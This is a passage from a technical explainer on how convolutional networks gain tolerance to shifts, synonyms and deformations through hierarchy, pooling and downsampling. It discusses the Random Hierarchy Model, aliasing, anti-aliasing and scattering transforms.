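To find out whether trained networks do something like this, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced all the pairs in an input with random synonyms and measured how much a layer's representation changed. They divided this change by the average difference between the layer's representations of two unrelated inputs, and called the ratio synonymic sensitivity. A ratio near 1 means the layer treats synonyms as different inputs, and a ratio near 0 means it has become invariant to swapping them. Swapping synonyms is roughly analogous to slightly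 distorting a photograph.

The second layer's sensitivity fell from near 1 to near 0 as the training set grew past n_c × m^L examples, which is also where the test error fell. In a network trained on the larger case, the layers from the second onwards ignored swaps of input pairs, and the layers from the third onwards also ignored swaps one level up. These changes all appeared at about the same training set size. The first layer can't ignore these swaps by itself because it computes only weighted sums before its nonlinearity. To respond equally to all eight synonyms of each of eight features, a filter would have to satisfy 56 conditions with 16 weights.

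In these experiments, each filter covered one group of s positions and neighbouring filters did not overlap, so the grid shrank by a factor of s at every layer. Cagnetta and colleagues gave all the hidden layers the same number of channels, so the networks lost resolution without gaining feature depth. The vocabulary has the same size at every level of their hierarchy, so later layers have no more patterns to distinguish than earlier ones. The model therefore leaves out the growing variety of patterns that could require more channels in photographs.

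### Why it takes that many examples

A network has no access to the rules, so it has to work out the synonyms from labelled examples. In the small case above, counting would be enough. For each pair that can open an input, one can work out its share of the inputs in each class:

| First pair | Stands for | Share of class A | Share of class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy, xz, zx | P | 2/9 each | 0 |
| yy, yx, zz | Q | 0 | 2/9 each |
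| xx, yz, zy | R | 1/9 each | 1/9 each |

Pairs with the same shares are synonyms. The label carries information about the middle level of the hierarchy even though nobody labelled that level.

A limited training set gives only noisy estimates of these shares. In the larger case, eight choices at each of three levels give 512 routes from a class to the pair that opens the input. These routes are spread over 64 possible pairs, so each pair has eight on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number differs from eight by about √8, or 35%. This deviation is the signal, because it varies from one group of synonyms to another but not within a group.

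In a training set of P examples, about P/512 belong to the chosen class and open with the chosen pair, and this count varies by chance by about its own square root. With 512 examples, the average count is 1 and the chance variation is 100%, much larger than the signal. With 4,096 examples, the average count is 8 and the chance variation is 35%, the same size as the signal, so the signal begins to show. In general, the signal has relative size (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2) and the chance variation has relative size (P/(n_c·m·v))^(−1/2). They are equal when P = n_c × m^L, the number of examples the deep networks needed.

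This version of the calculation treats the 512 routes as independent, but a fuller one in the paper gives the same result. Cagnetta and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer network that receives only one group of input features, and showed that a single training step on the same number of examples makes it treat synonyms alike. Sharing weights across positions does not reduce the number of examples needed in that setting, because averaging over positions weakens the signal as much as the noise.

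If the number of examples needed depends on correlations between parts and labels, removing those correlations should make the task nearly impossible to learn. In the small case, let class A have the rules PP, QQ and RR, and class B the rules PQ, QR and RP. Every pair then makes up exactly 1/9 of both classes in either position, so counting the pairs at each position doesn't help tell the classes apart. Cagnetta and colleagues built larger hierarchies of this kind and trained convolutional networks whose layers matched the tree. The networks did little better than guessing even after seeing more than 90% of all possible examples, particularly with vocabularies larger than two. Hierarchy alone therefore doesn't make a task learnable, even for a network of the right shape.

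The network must also learn new features. With a certain scaling of the weights, training a very wide network barely changes its hidden layers and only adjusts how it weighs its initial features, which theorists call the lazy regime. Cagnetta and colleagues trained matched convolutional networks in this regime, and the networks' error stayed well above zero even when the training set contained nearly all possible examples. On small training sets, the lazy networks performed about as well as the others, since fixed features can also detect a correlation between one part of the input and the label. But they cannot merge synonyms into a new symbol, so they cannot reduce the problem to a shorter, easier one.

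Deep fully connected networks, which have no filters, pooling or grid to shrink, also learned the task, with about s^L times as many examples as the matched convolutional networks. That would be around 32,800 examples in the larger case. Giving them more layers than the hierarchy has levels made little difference. The argument therefore favours network depth, but not convolution or falling resolution. Convolution could still save many examples in practice, because s^L is the number of inputs, and a photograph has thousands.

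It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, would need between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples if it had three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature. That is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose those numbers of levels and synonyms because they seemed reasonable, and the range of estimates is so wide that many theories would fit it.

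Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), gives somewhat better evidence. It applies a hierarchical model of this type to diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise step by step. The theory predicts a phase transition, an abrupt change at some point in this process, and Favero found one with both images and text. This supports the idea that natural images have a compositional structure, but it doesn't test whether a classifier uses that structure in the way the Random Hierarchy Model suggests. Favero also shows that very wide convolutional networks can escape the curse of dimensionality when the task is merely local, so part of what convolutional networks gain on images may not require a hierarchy.

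### Learning one level at a time

Suppose eight inputs are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is their product. This is an extreme case of the failure on uncorrelated hierarchies. The function is hierarchically local because a network can compute it by multiplying the inputs in pairs and then multiplying the results. Poggio and colleagues call the product of all the inputs the prototypical compositional function. But seven of the inputs give no information about the label without the eighth, so no pair of inputs is correlated with it. A small deep network can represent the product, but gradient-based training can't learn it efficiently as the number of inputs grows.

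Several theories from 2026 identify hierarchies that training can learn, and they agree that each level must leave a detectable trace in the labels. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network learns the Random Hierarchy Model from roughly m^L examples. Gradient descent trains the network one layer at a time, starting nearest the input. Each layer learns to predict the label from its own small group of inputs, which is enough to map synonyms close together, and its output becomes the next layer's input. The proof assumes that the designer knows the size of the groups and that the rules meet mild regularity conditions.

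Ren and colleagues trace the success of the method to three properties. First, the label correlates with the lower-level features. Second, a layer that fits this correlation doesn't also fit higher-level parts of the task. Fitting those parts too early would leave errors that later layers can't undo. Third, a layer that predicts well learns features that the next layer can use. These properties are sufficient for the method but not necessary for learning in general. The proof covers only half of the original conjecture, because nobody has shown that every shallow network needs exponentially many examples.

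When labels give no detectable signal about the lower levels of a hierarchy, a teacher can add labels that do. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, studied tasks in which each example has many labels, and the harder labels are simple functions of easier ones. For an image, the easier labels might include "curved line" and the harder ones "leaf". Daniely proved that layer-by-layer training of a residual network learns such tasks efficiently, even when the hierarchy is very deep and the algorithm isn't told which labels are easy. For any circuit of moderate size, Daniely can construct a set of labels that includes the circuit's output and that a network can learn. Some of these circuits compute functions that would probably be impossible to learn from their final output alone. The theorem requires every example to come with all of its labels, but Daniely points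 out that real datasets usually give just one.

With only one label per example, a learner needs a way to search for traces. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, use a matrix for this. For every pair of features i and j, it holds the average over the training set of

y × z_i × z_j,

where y is the label and z_i and z_j are the values of the two features. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues, positive or negative, are the combinations of features whose squares correlate most strongly with the label.

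Suppose two independent inputs, x1 and x2, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Neither input correlates with the label. But if we multiply the label by each pair of inputs and average over examples, we get a matrix whose expected value has 0 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and one of its eigenvectors corresponds to x1 + x2. This sum is +2 or −2 when the label is +1 and 0 when the label is −1, so its square reveals the label. If the label is instead the product of eight such inputs, the expected value of every entry is 0, so the matrix doesn't help find useful features.

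Tabanelli and colleagues applied the method to a task with two levels. The task first computes d^a hidden features from d random inputs, each a quadratic function of the inputs. It then computes one quadratic function of those features, which determines the label. If the label is the value of that function, it is a degree-four polynomial in the inputs, and a method with fixed features needs on the order of d^4 examples. A method that recovers the hidden features first should need only about d^(2+a). With 100 inputs and ten hidden features (a = 1/2), that is about 100,000 examples instead of 100 million.

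They have proved part of this, for a below 1/3. Their theorem shows that the matrix contains the expected signal along the true hidden features, but it is still a conjecture that the leading eigenvectors recover those features. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs and a = 1/2, the error dropped at about the predicted number of examples. The theorem also requires the label to have a linear correlation with the last hidden value, which is its version of the condition on traces. If the label were the absolute value of that number, the correlation would vanish and the theorem would not apply.

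Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, used the same matrix to explain more generally how deep networks find features. At each layer, their procedure computes the matrix from the current features, keeps the leading eigenvectors, and passes them through a random nonlinear layer to make the next set of features. They derive it as an approximation to layer-by-layer gradient descent early in training, when the weights start very small. A feature becomes learnable once its true correlation with the label exceeds the noise from a finite training set. This noise shrinks with more examples and grows with the number of directions left to search. On this account, depth helps when each layer makes the next useful feature detectable, and Dandi and colleagues write that a deep model "does not benefit from arbitrary compositions".

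These theories are not fully independent, since Yatin Dandi and Florent Krzakala co-wrote three of the four papers. Most of the evidence also comes from artificial tasks, but Dandi and colleagues tested their procedure on photographs from CIFAR-10, with the categories merged into animals and vehicles. They predicted how many examples each feature of a fully connected network would need to emerge, and the features emerged near the predicted numbers. With few examples or early in training, the procedure matched or beat gradient descent, but gradient descent overtook it with more examples and longer training. The convolutional version, applied directly to the pixels, first found a colour contrast and then filters that resemble edge detectors, without backpropagation. At least the labels "animal" and "vehicle" correlate with simple local patterns strongly enough for a first layer to find them.

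## How pooling makes features tolerant of shifts and distortions

LeCun and colleagues reduced resolution so that small changes in a feature's position would matter less. Adding up responses over a region discards their positions within it, because the sum is the same however they are arranged. It is harder to establish whether trained networks get their tolerance this way, and whether they need to reduce resolution to get it.

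### Summing over positions and over channels

A convolution is equivariant, so shifting the input by t positions turns the response y(i) into y(i − t). The sum over all positions doesn't depend on t:

Σ y(i − t) = Σ y(i).

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, call this operation spatial pooling. In the bright-bar example, each row of the edge filter's output after the ReLU was 3, 3, 0, 0, which sums to 6. If the bar moves one step right, each row becomes 0, 3, 3, 0 and still sums to 6. If it moves one step left, each row becomes 3, 0, 0, 0 and sums to 3, because part of the response has moved off the grid. The invariance is therefore exact only away from the borders. Pooling over a small window gives only partial invariance, as in the toy network.

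Most distortions are more complicated than a shift. When a person turns their head slightly, the nose moves further across the picture than the ears. In a small enough neighbourhood, any smooth, reversible distortion (a diffeomorphism) is close to a shift combined with some stretching, rotation or shearing. Spatial pooling makes features tolerant of the shift, but not of the other changes.

For rotation, a layer can have several filters that are rotated copies of one another, and the next layer can add up their channels. Tomasini and colleagues call this channel pooling. Take the filter from the worked example, which responds to an edge with its bright side on the right, and rotate it by quarter turns to get three more. After the ReLU, the four channels respond to an edge as follows:

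| Bright side of the edge | Original filter | Quarter turn | Half turn | Three-quarter turn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The sum indicates an edge but not which way it faces. The tolerance is only approximate between quarter turns, since a diagonal edge through the centre of the patch can give 2 on each of two filters, for a sum of 4. Channel pooling is another reason for a network to have many channels, because it can only pool over rotations or stretches if an earlier layer has a separate channel for each.

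An ordinary convolution can learn both spatial and channel pooling, so neither needs a special layer. A filter with equal weights at every position adds up the values in its neighbourhood, which pools over space, and the weights that combine input channels can learn to pool across channels.

### Networks without pooling layers

Around 2015, designers began to replace pooling layers with convolutions of stride 2 without losing accuracy. This cast doubt on the belief that pooling layers gave convolutional networks their tolerance to distortion. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (Ruderman, Rabinowitz et al., 2018) tested that belief directly.

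They distorted photographs by laying a coarse grid of control points over each one, moving every point in a random direction, and smoothly interpolating the movement in between. The grid was 5×5 for ImageNet pictures, with points moving up to 10 pixels in each direction, and 3×3 for CIFAR-10 pictures, with points moving up to 2 pixels. A person would probably give the distorted picture the same label. To measure each layer's sensitivity to the distortion, they divided the change in its representation by the median distance between the representations of two different pictures. Cagnetta and colleagues later measured synonymic sensitivity in much the same way.

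The networks were variants of VGG that halved the height and width of the grid after each block of convolutions. Ruderman and colleagues compared five ways of doing this:

- keeping the top left value of each 2×2 block and dropping the other three
- max pooling
- average pooling
- a 2×2 convolution with stride 2
- the same convolution followed by normalisation and a ReLU

On ImageNet, they compared only max pooling and the last of these, to save computation.

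Before training, the networks with pooling were much less sensitive to distortion than those without it. After training, the differences had almost disappeared, and sensitivity changed from layer to layer in much the same way in all the networks. The networks with max pooling had become considerably more sensitive during training. Ruderman and colleagues concluded that pooling layers give an untrained network too much tolerance, which training then has to reduce.

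They attributed the tolerance of the networks without pooling to smooth filters, whose neighbouring weights are similar. A smooth filter acts roughly like a blur followed by a coarser filter. For example, a filter with weights 1, 2, 1 gives the same result as adding neighbouring pairs twice in a row. To measure smoothness, they divided the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights by the sum of the absolute weights. A 3×3 filter with equal weights scores 0, the edge filter from the worked example scores 1, a random filter about 1.87, and a checkerboard of 1 and −1 about 2.67.

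Several experiments support this explanation. Blurring the random initial filters made untrained networks less sensitive to distortion. Ruderman and colleagues also created classification tasks whose classes each consisted of distorted copies of a single handwritten digit, and networks trained on stronger distortions learned smoother filters. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, filters became smoother with training in every architecture, but architectures trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels ended up with very different patterns of sensitivity. Training on real labels therefore seems to lead networks to a particular amount of tolerance, whatever kind of downsampling they use.

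The title's "neither necessary nor sufficient" refers to pooling layers placed between the convolutions. The experiments give good evidence that a network doesn't need those layers to become tolerant. They are much weaker evidence about pooling as an operation, since smooth filters also pool, and every network averaged each channel over the whole grid before classifying. The study also didn't test whether resolution has to fall, because all five variants halved the grid the same number of times. The "not sufficient" claim assumes that the tolerance a network has after training is the amount the task requires. That is plausible, since different architectures converge on similar amounts, but Ruderman and colleagues didn't vary tolerance separately to see how accuracy changed. They also measured only average distortions of one artificial kind.

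### Tolerance relative to noise

If tolerance helps a network classify, then better networks should be more tolerant. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, found that tolerance to distortion alone didn't strongly predict accuracy. A much better predictor was tolerance to distortion compared with tolerance to random noise of the same size. In the notation of Tomasini and colleagues, who continued this work, the measures for a layer or output f are

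```
D = average |f(distorted x) − f(x)|²  /  average |f(x1) − f(x2)|²
G = average |f(x + noise) − f(x)|²    /  average |f(x1) − f(x2)|²
R = D / G
```

where x, x1 and x2 are test images. D is the sensitivity to distortion and G the sensitivity to noise. The noise changes the pixels by as much in total as the distortion does, so R below 1 means that a distortion affects the network less than an equally large random change. In the main experiments, the distortions moved pixels near the centre of the image by about one pixel on average.

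At the start of training, R was close to 1 in every architecture and dataset. After training, it was usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in the best networks, and it fell steadily from layer to layer. Petrini and colleagues trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.97 between R and test error. The error was about 0.2 × √R, which is 20% when R is 1 and 2% when R is 0.01.

The networks needed many examples to learn low values of R. On CIFAR-10, R started to fall only after about 1,000 training images, and then fell roughly in inverse proportion to their number. Simpler networks barely learned to lower R. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, R rose during training. In a version of LeNet, which has pooling layers, R fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets. This is further evidence that pooling layers aren't enough to make R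 low.

The result for G was unexpected. Networks that were more sensitive to noise had lower test error, even when Tomasini and colleagues added noise to the training images. Sensitivity to noise seemed unlikely to help a network classify, so they looked for a mechanism that would produce both the sensitivity and the lower error.

To separate the two kinds of pooling, they first shuffled the channels of a trained network, randomly changing which channels of one layer fed which filters of the next but leaving the weights inside each filter alone. This destroys channel pooling, which depends on combining particular channels, but preserves spatial pooling, which happens inside each filter. If the network had used only spatial pooling, R would have fallen from layer to layer as much as before the shuffle, and if it had used only channel pooling, R would have stayed flat. In VGG networks trained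 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, R still fell but not as far, so the networks used both.

The filters gave similar evidence. Any 3×3 filter is a weighted sum of nine basic patterns, which range from nine equal weights to a rapidly alternating checkerboard. In an 11-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, training strengthened the smooth patterns in layers 2 to 6, but not in layers 1, 7 and 8, where shuffling the channels made the most difference. In the network trained on ImageNet, all the convolutional layers except the first became smoother. Much of the spatial pooling thus happens in the middle of a network, and on CIFAR-10 the last layers seem to rely on combinations of channels instead.

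### A task with two pixels

To study spatial pooling, Tomasini and colleagues designed a task that requires only spatial pooling. Each image is blank apart from two bright pixels. The label is +1 if the distance between them is less than a chosen length ξ and −1 if it is greater, and a gap between the two classes ensures that moving a pixel by one step doesn't change the label. A second version divides the image into blocks of width ξ, and the label is +1 if both pixels are in the same block.

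A network can solve both versions by counting bright pixels inside a window, and the trained networks did this. In a one-dimensional version of the first task, the average filter in the first layer had weights of 0.013, 0.002 and −0.007 before training and 0.293, 0.261 and 0.293 afterwards, which is close to plain averaging. Shuffling the channels made almost no difference, so the channels were all doing nearly the same thing.

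This makes the effect of pooling simple enough to calculate. Let A be the effective receptive field, here the width over which a single bright pixel spreads by layer k. Up to constant factors, the predictions are:

| | Stride 1 | Stride equal to the filter width F |
|---|---|---|
| Effective receptive field, A | √k | F^k |
| Sensitivity to deformation, D | A^(−2) | A^(−1) |
| Sensitivity to noise, G | A | A |
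| Relative sensitivity, R | A^(−3) | A^(−2) |

With stride 1, repeated averaging spreads each bright pixel into a bell curve whose width grows as √k, as Luo and colleagues found for effective receptive fields in general. Moving the pixel one step moves the whole curve one step. A wider curve overlaps more with its shifted copy, so the change is about 1/A of the curve's size. D is the square of this, or about A^(−2).

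With a stride equal to the filter width, the windows don't overlap, and each output counts the bright pixels in its own block of F^k pixels. A one-step move usually leaves a pixel in the same block, so the outputs don't change. If the pixel crosses into the next block, one count falls by 1 and the next rises by 1. With filters of width 2, the blocks are 8 pixels wide after three layers, so this happens once in every 8 moves. After five layers it happens once in 32. Since the size of the change stays the same and only its frequency falls, D is proportional to 1/A.

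For a given receptive field, the network without strides is therefore more tolerant, but strides widen the receptive field far faster. With stride 1, D falls as 1/k, so reducing it by a factor of 32 takes about 32 times as many layers, whereas with stride 2 it takes only five more. In this model, tolerance doesn't require a shrinking grid, but a shrinking grid achieves it with far fewer layers.

The noise result comes from the ReLU. Random noise is as often negative as positive, so when a filter adds up n noisy values, most of the noise cancels and the total grows only as √n. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero before the sum, so the total grows in proportion to n. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average value after a ReLU is about 0.4, so a sum over 64 positions comes to about 26, compared with a typical size of 8 without the ReLU.

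With a stride, each output at layer k sums rectified noise from A pixels, so its squared change grows as A². The number of outputs shrinks as 1/A, so G is proportional to A. With stride 1, the rectified noise becomes an even background that further averaging doesn't reduce, while the bright pixels spread out and become fainter, and G again grows as A.

If this is right, a function that treats positive and negative values symmetrically should remove the effect. To test this, Tomasini and colleagues replaced the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that passes negative values as well as positive ones. D changed little in the early layers, but G stayed nearly flat through most of the network. High sensitivity to noise therefore appears to be a by-product of pooling in ReLU networks, which could explain why it accompanies good performance without causing it. This also means R partly measures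 how much a network pools, and comparing R between networks with different nonlinearities could be misleading.

In experiments, the sensitivities followed the predicted powers of A through most of the layers. One network had twelve layers with stride 1 and the other had seven with stride 2, and both reached zero test error. Tomasini and colleagues had to add noise that was already rectified to match the noise law in the first task, because ordinary noise didn't follow it in a network of this size. The theory also models only a single channel, so it leaves out the channel pooling they had found in networks trained on photographs.

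### Why striding breaks shifts

In the two-pixel task with strides, most moves change nothing, but a few change an output completely. This also happens in large networks and can change their answer. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed that shifting a photograph by one pixel can drastically change a modern network's output.

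The cause is aliasing, which happens when samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern. If a row of responses alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and a layer keeps every second value, the output is all 0s. If the input moves one step, the output is all 1s. Either way, the striped pattern becomes uniform. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) explains that, in general, two pure waves give identical samples if their frequencies differ by a multiple of the sampling rate. The same effect makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards.

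Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with max pooling. The input is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the layer takes the maximum of each successive pair, so the output is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the input shifts by one step, the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. Max pooling with stride 2 is equivalent to two separate steps, and only the second causes the trouble:

```
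input                                   0    0    1    1    0    0    1    1
maximum of each value and the next      0    1    1    1    0    1    1    1
   keep every second value              0         1         0         1
   keep the others                           1         1         1         1

the same maxima after blurring         .5  .75    1  .75   .5  .75    1  .75
   keep every second value             .5         1        .5         1
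   keep the others                          .75       .75       .75       .75
```

Taking the maximum at every position is equivariant, but dropping half of the results is not, because a shift by one step changes which half the layer drops. Signal engineers usually solve this by blurring before they sample, to smooth out patterns too fine for the new grid. Zhang put a blur between the two steps. In this example, a blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ makes the two possible outputs much more alike. The same method works for a strided convolution, which Zhang replaced with a convolution at stride 1 followed by a ReLU, a blur and sampling.

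The problem builds up through a network. Before the first downsampling step, a convolutional network is exactly shift-equivariant, apart from effects at the borders. After one halving of resolution, the response is sure to shift exactly only if the input shifts by an even number of pixels. After five halvings, the input must shift by a multiple of 32 pixels, and 32 pixels is the full width of a CIFAR-10 image. Zhang measured this loss layer by layer in a VGG network and found that equivariance fell at each downsampling step, but much less if the network blurred its feature maps first.

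Zhang measured the effect on the final answer by shifting each test image in two different ways and counting how often the network gave both versions the same label, a measure called consistency. The CIFAR-10 accuracies in the table are for randomly shifted images.

| Network and training data | Blur weights | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | none | 89.2% | 76.2% |
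| | 1, 2, 1 | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 91.3% | 77.0% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10, no shifted training images | none | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| | 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1 | 98.1% | 93.0% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10, with shifted training images | none | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| | 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1 | 98.8% | 93.2% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 gives different labels to two shifted versions of the same picture about 11% of the time, and a blur removes about a fifth of those disagreements. Doubling the number of layers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raised consistency by only 0.6 points. Blurring also improved accuracy on ImageNet, which surprised Zhang because a blur removes information. On CIFAR-10, training on shifted images produced most of the same gain in consistency, and adding the strongest blur then slightly reduced accuracy.

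Removing the strides altogether would also solve the problem, but the later blocks of VGG-13 would need up to 256 times as much computation, while the strongest blur added only about 12% to the running time. As in the two-pixel task, shrinking the grid widens the receptive field with little computation but introduces errors.

Networks don't seem to learn the best blur. When Zhang let training adjust the blur weights, accuracy stayed about the same, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-weight filter. Zhang pointed out that training doesn't directly reward consistency. Average pooling is a mild blur, so it gave LeNet-5 some protection against aliasing. Later networks lost that protection when designers switched to max pooling and strides.

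### Choosing which samples to keep

Blurring reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Azulay and Weiss later tested blurred networks and found much less improvement on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For pictures unlike the training photographs, such as those with the object in an unusual place, a one-pixel shift still changed the top answer up to 20% of the time. They suspected the nonlinearities were the cause. A blur prevents aliasing in a purely linear system, but a ReLU can create new fine patterns after the blur, which the next sampling step can then alias.

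*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) takes a different approach, called adaptive polyphase sampling. Halving a grid in both directions means choosing one of four interleaved subgrids, each made of the even or odd rows and the even or odd columns. An ordinary stride always keeps the subgrid in the same position. Adaptive sampling instead compares the four and keeps, for example, the one with the most energy (the largest sum of squares). In Zhang's example, the maxima 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 split into 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, and the layer keeps the second set, which has more energy. A shift by one step swaps the two sets, but the layer still keeps the 1s. Blurring can't match this exactness, but combining the two methods improved accuracy further.

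The exactness holds only for wrap-around shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture return on the other. Real camera movements bring new content into view, which no sampling rule can make up for. Later work has mostly refined how the layer chooses a subgrid. Learnable polyphase sampling replaces the fixed energy rule with a small network that learns which subgrid to keep and does no downsampling itself. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) extends both versions to networks that compute with complex numbers. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) goes further with a downsampling step whose output is identical for every wrap-around shift of its input. That suits a classifier, but the output no longer records the picture's original position, which a system that locates objects would need.

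### Tolerance and the hierarchy

R might correlate with the test error because tolerance improves classification directly, or because good networks learn something else that produces both tolerance and accuracy. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) argue for the second explanation using a modified Random Hierarchy Model, the artificial task in which random rules expand a label into smaller and smaller features.

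The sparse model is based on the observation that a few lines are enough to draw a recognisable dog, and small changes in the distances between the lines don't turn it into something else. Sparse features have blank space between them, so they have room to move. At every level of the hierarchy, the model places each feature at random in its own small patch, together with s₀ blanks. A blank at one level becomes a block of blanks at the next.

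In the small case used earlier, the feature P could appear as xy, xz or zx. With one blank per feature, xy can take four forms:

```
x . y .      x . . y      . x y .      . x . y
```

P now has 3 × 4 = 12 forms instead of 3, all with the same label. Some differ in which synonym they contain, and others only in the positions of the letters, which is a simple kind of deformation.

Tomasini and Wyart trained networks whose layers matched the levels of the hierarchy. They found that the number of examples needed was about

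- n_c × m^L × (s₀ + 1)^L without weight sharing, and
- n_c × m^L × (s₀ + 1)² for convolutional networks,

leaving out constant factors. As before, n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. Without blanks, both reduce to the law for the original model. With eight classes, eight synonyms, five levels and one blank per feature, the blanks multiply the requirement by 32 in the first case but by only 4 in the second. Weight sharing thus saves many examples when features can move, whereas it had made little difference in the original model, where every feature had a fixed place.

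The factor for networks without weight sharing arises because each weight in the first layer is attached to a single input position, which contains a feature rather than a blank in only a fraction (s₀ + 1)^(−L) of the examples. With five levels and one blank per feature, that is one example in 32, so the network needs 32 times as many examples to detect the same correlation with the label. Tomasini and Wyart have no explanation for the square in the convolutional case.

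Sparse tasks can still be easier than dense ones of the same input size. Suppose inputs are 64 positions long, with two features per group, eight classes, and eight synonyms per feature. Without blanks, the hierarchy needs six levels to fill the input, and the formula for networks without weight sharing gives 8 × 8^6, or about 2.1 million training examples. With one blank per feature, three levels are enough, and the formula gives 8 × 8³ × 2³, or about 33,000. The blanks make each feature harder to find, but they halve the number of levels to learn.

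Tomasini and Wyart then measured how much the second layer's representation changed when they swapped synonyms and when they moved features within their patches. Both sensitivities and the test error fell at about the same training set size. The same happened in standard architectures, including VGG and ResNet.

Their explanation extends the one for the original model, in which a network groups synonyms because they correlate with the label in the same way. All 12 forms of P have the same correlation with the label, whether they differ in letters or in spacing, so the network learns to tolerate synonyms and deformations together. On this account, tolerance to deformation is correlated with low test error because both are signs that the network has learned the hierarchy.

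The argument holds without pooling layers, since even fully connected networks became tolerant of both changes when they learned the sparse task. But when Petrini and colleagues trained a fully connected network on photographs, it never became relatively tolerant, and they thought it would need a huge training set to do so. The convolutional structure may therefore matter mainly because it reduces the number of examples needed.

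Tomasini and Wyart couldn't test their main prediction on photographs, because nobody has a reliable way to swap synonyms in a real image. They suggest using diffusion models to change a picture's small details while keeping its overall content, by adding noise and then removing it. If their account is right, then as the training set grows, a network's tolerance to such swaps should improve along with its accuracy and its tolerance to deformation.

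## Where the spatial detail goes when resolution falls

Pooling makes a network tolerant of shifts by discarding positions, but the network still has to tell a seven from its mirror image, so some of the spatial detail must survive in another form. Information theory limits how much can survive. The mutual information I(X; T) is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces one's uncertainty about X. If X is the image, and each layer computes its output T only from the output of the layer before, then

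I(X; T1) ≥ I(X; T2) ≥ I(X; T3) ≥ …

Each layer of a convolutional network is computed from the one before it, so by the data processing inequality it can't hold more information about the image than the previous layer does. For the same reason, no layer holds more information about what a picture shows than the pixels do. In a residual network, this limit applies from block to block.

The toy network with the bright bar illustrates the inequality. Suppose the bar is equally likely to be in its original position, one step left or one step right. The image then holds log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits about the bar's position.

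| Position of the bar | First channel, pooled | Second channel, pooled | Second-layer unit, before its bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step left | 3 0 | 3 3 | 12 |
| Original | 3 0 | 0 3 | 12 |
| One step right | 3 3 | 0 3 | 12 |

Each channel alone fails to distinguish two of the three positions, so it carries only 0.92 bits of information about position. Together, the two channels distinguish all three and carry the full 1.58 bits, even though pooling has halved the grid. The second-layer unit carries no information about position.

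Losing information can make the rest easier to use. In the earlier example, where the label is the product of two random inputs x1 and x2, each +1 or −1, the inputs hold 2 bits, but a linear classifier can't compute the label from them. A layer that computes |x1 + x2| keeps only 1 bit, and a linear classifier can compute the label from that. Since no layer can add information, a hierarchy can only put it into a more usable form or discard it.

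### Recovering what averaging removes

In the scattering transform, a convolutional network with fixed filters, one can follow exactly what each layer loses and what the next one recovers. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, used wavelets as the filters. A wavelet is a short ripple with a particular width and orientation, whose positive and negative parts cancel. Averaging a wavelet's responses over the image gives 0, just as the edge filter's raw responses to the bar did, so the network takes their absolute values first. It then blurs the result over a window 2^J pixels wide. Writing ⋆ for convolution, φ for the blur and ψ for a wavelet, the outputs are

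- order 0: x ⋆ φ
- order 1: |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ
- order 2: ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

There is one first-order channel for each choice of ψ₁, and one second-order channel for each pair.

The blur in the first-order channels removes any variation within the window. The second wavelet recovers it, because the network applies ψ₂ to the absolute values before they are blurred. For example, take two rows of edge strengths, and let the second filter subtract each value from the next, wrapping around at the end:

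```
edge strengths       average     absolute differences     average
2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2         2         0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0            0
4 4 0 0 4 4 0 0         2         0 4 0 4 0 4 0 4            2
```

An even texture and a row of separate edges can have the same first average but different second averages. The second average loses the positions of the differences, though a third wavelet could recover some of that information. Bruna and Mallat show two very different images with the same first-order coefficients but clearly different second-order ones.

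The number of channels must therefore grow as the window widens. With six orientations, J widths and two orders, there are 1 + 6J + 18J(J − 1) channels. Each second-order channel only needs a second wavelet wider than its first, because taking absolute values moves the signal to coarser scales. The table gives this count and the share of a picture's energy (its sum of squares) that Bruna and Mallat measured at each order, averaged over a set of photographs.

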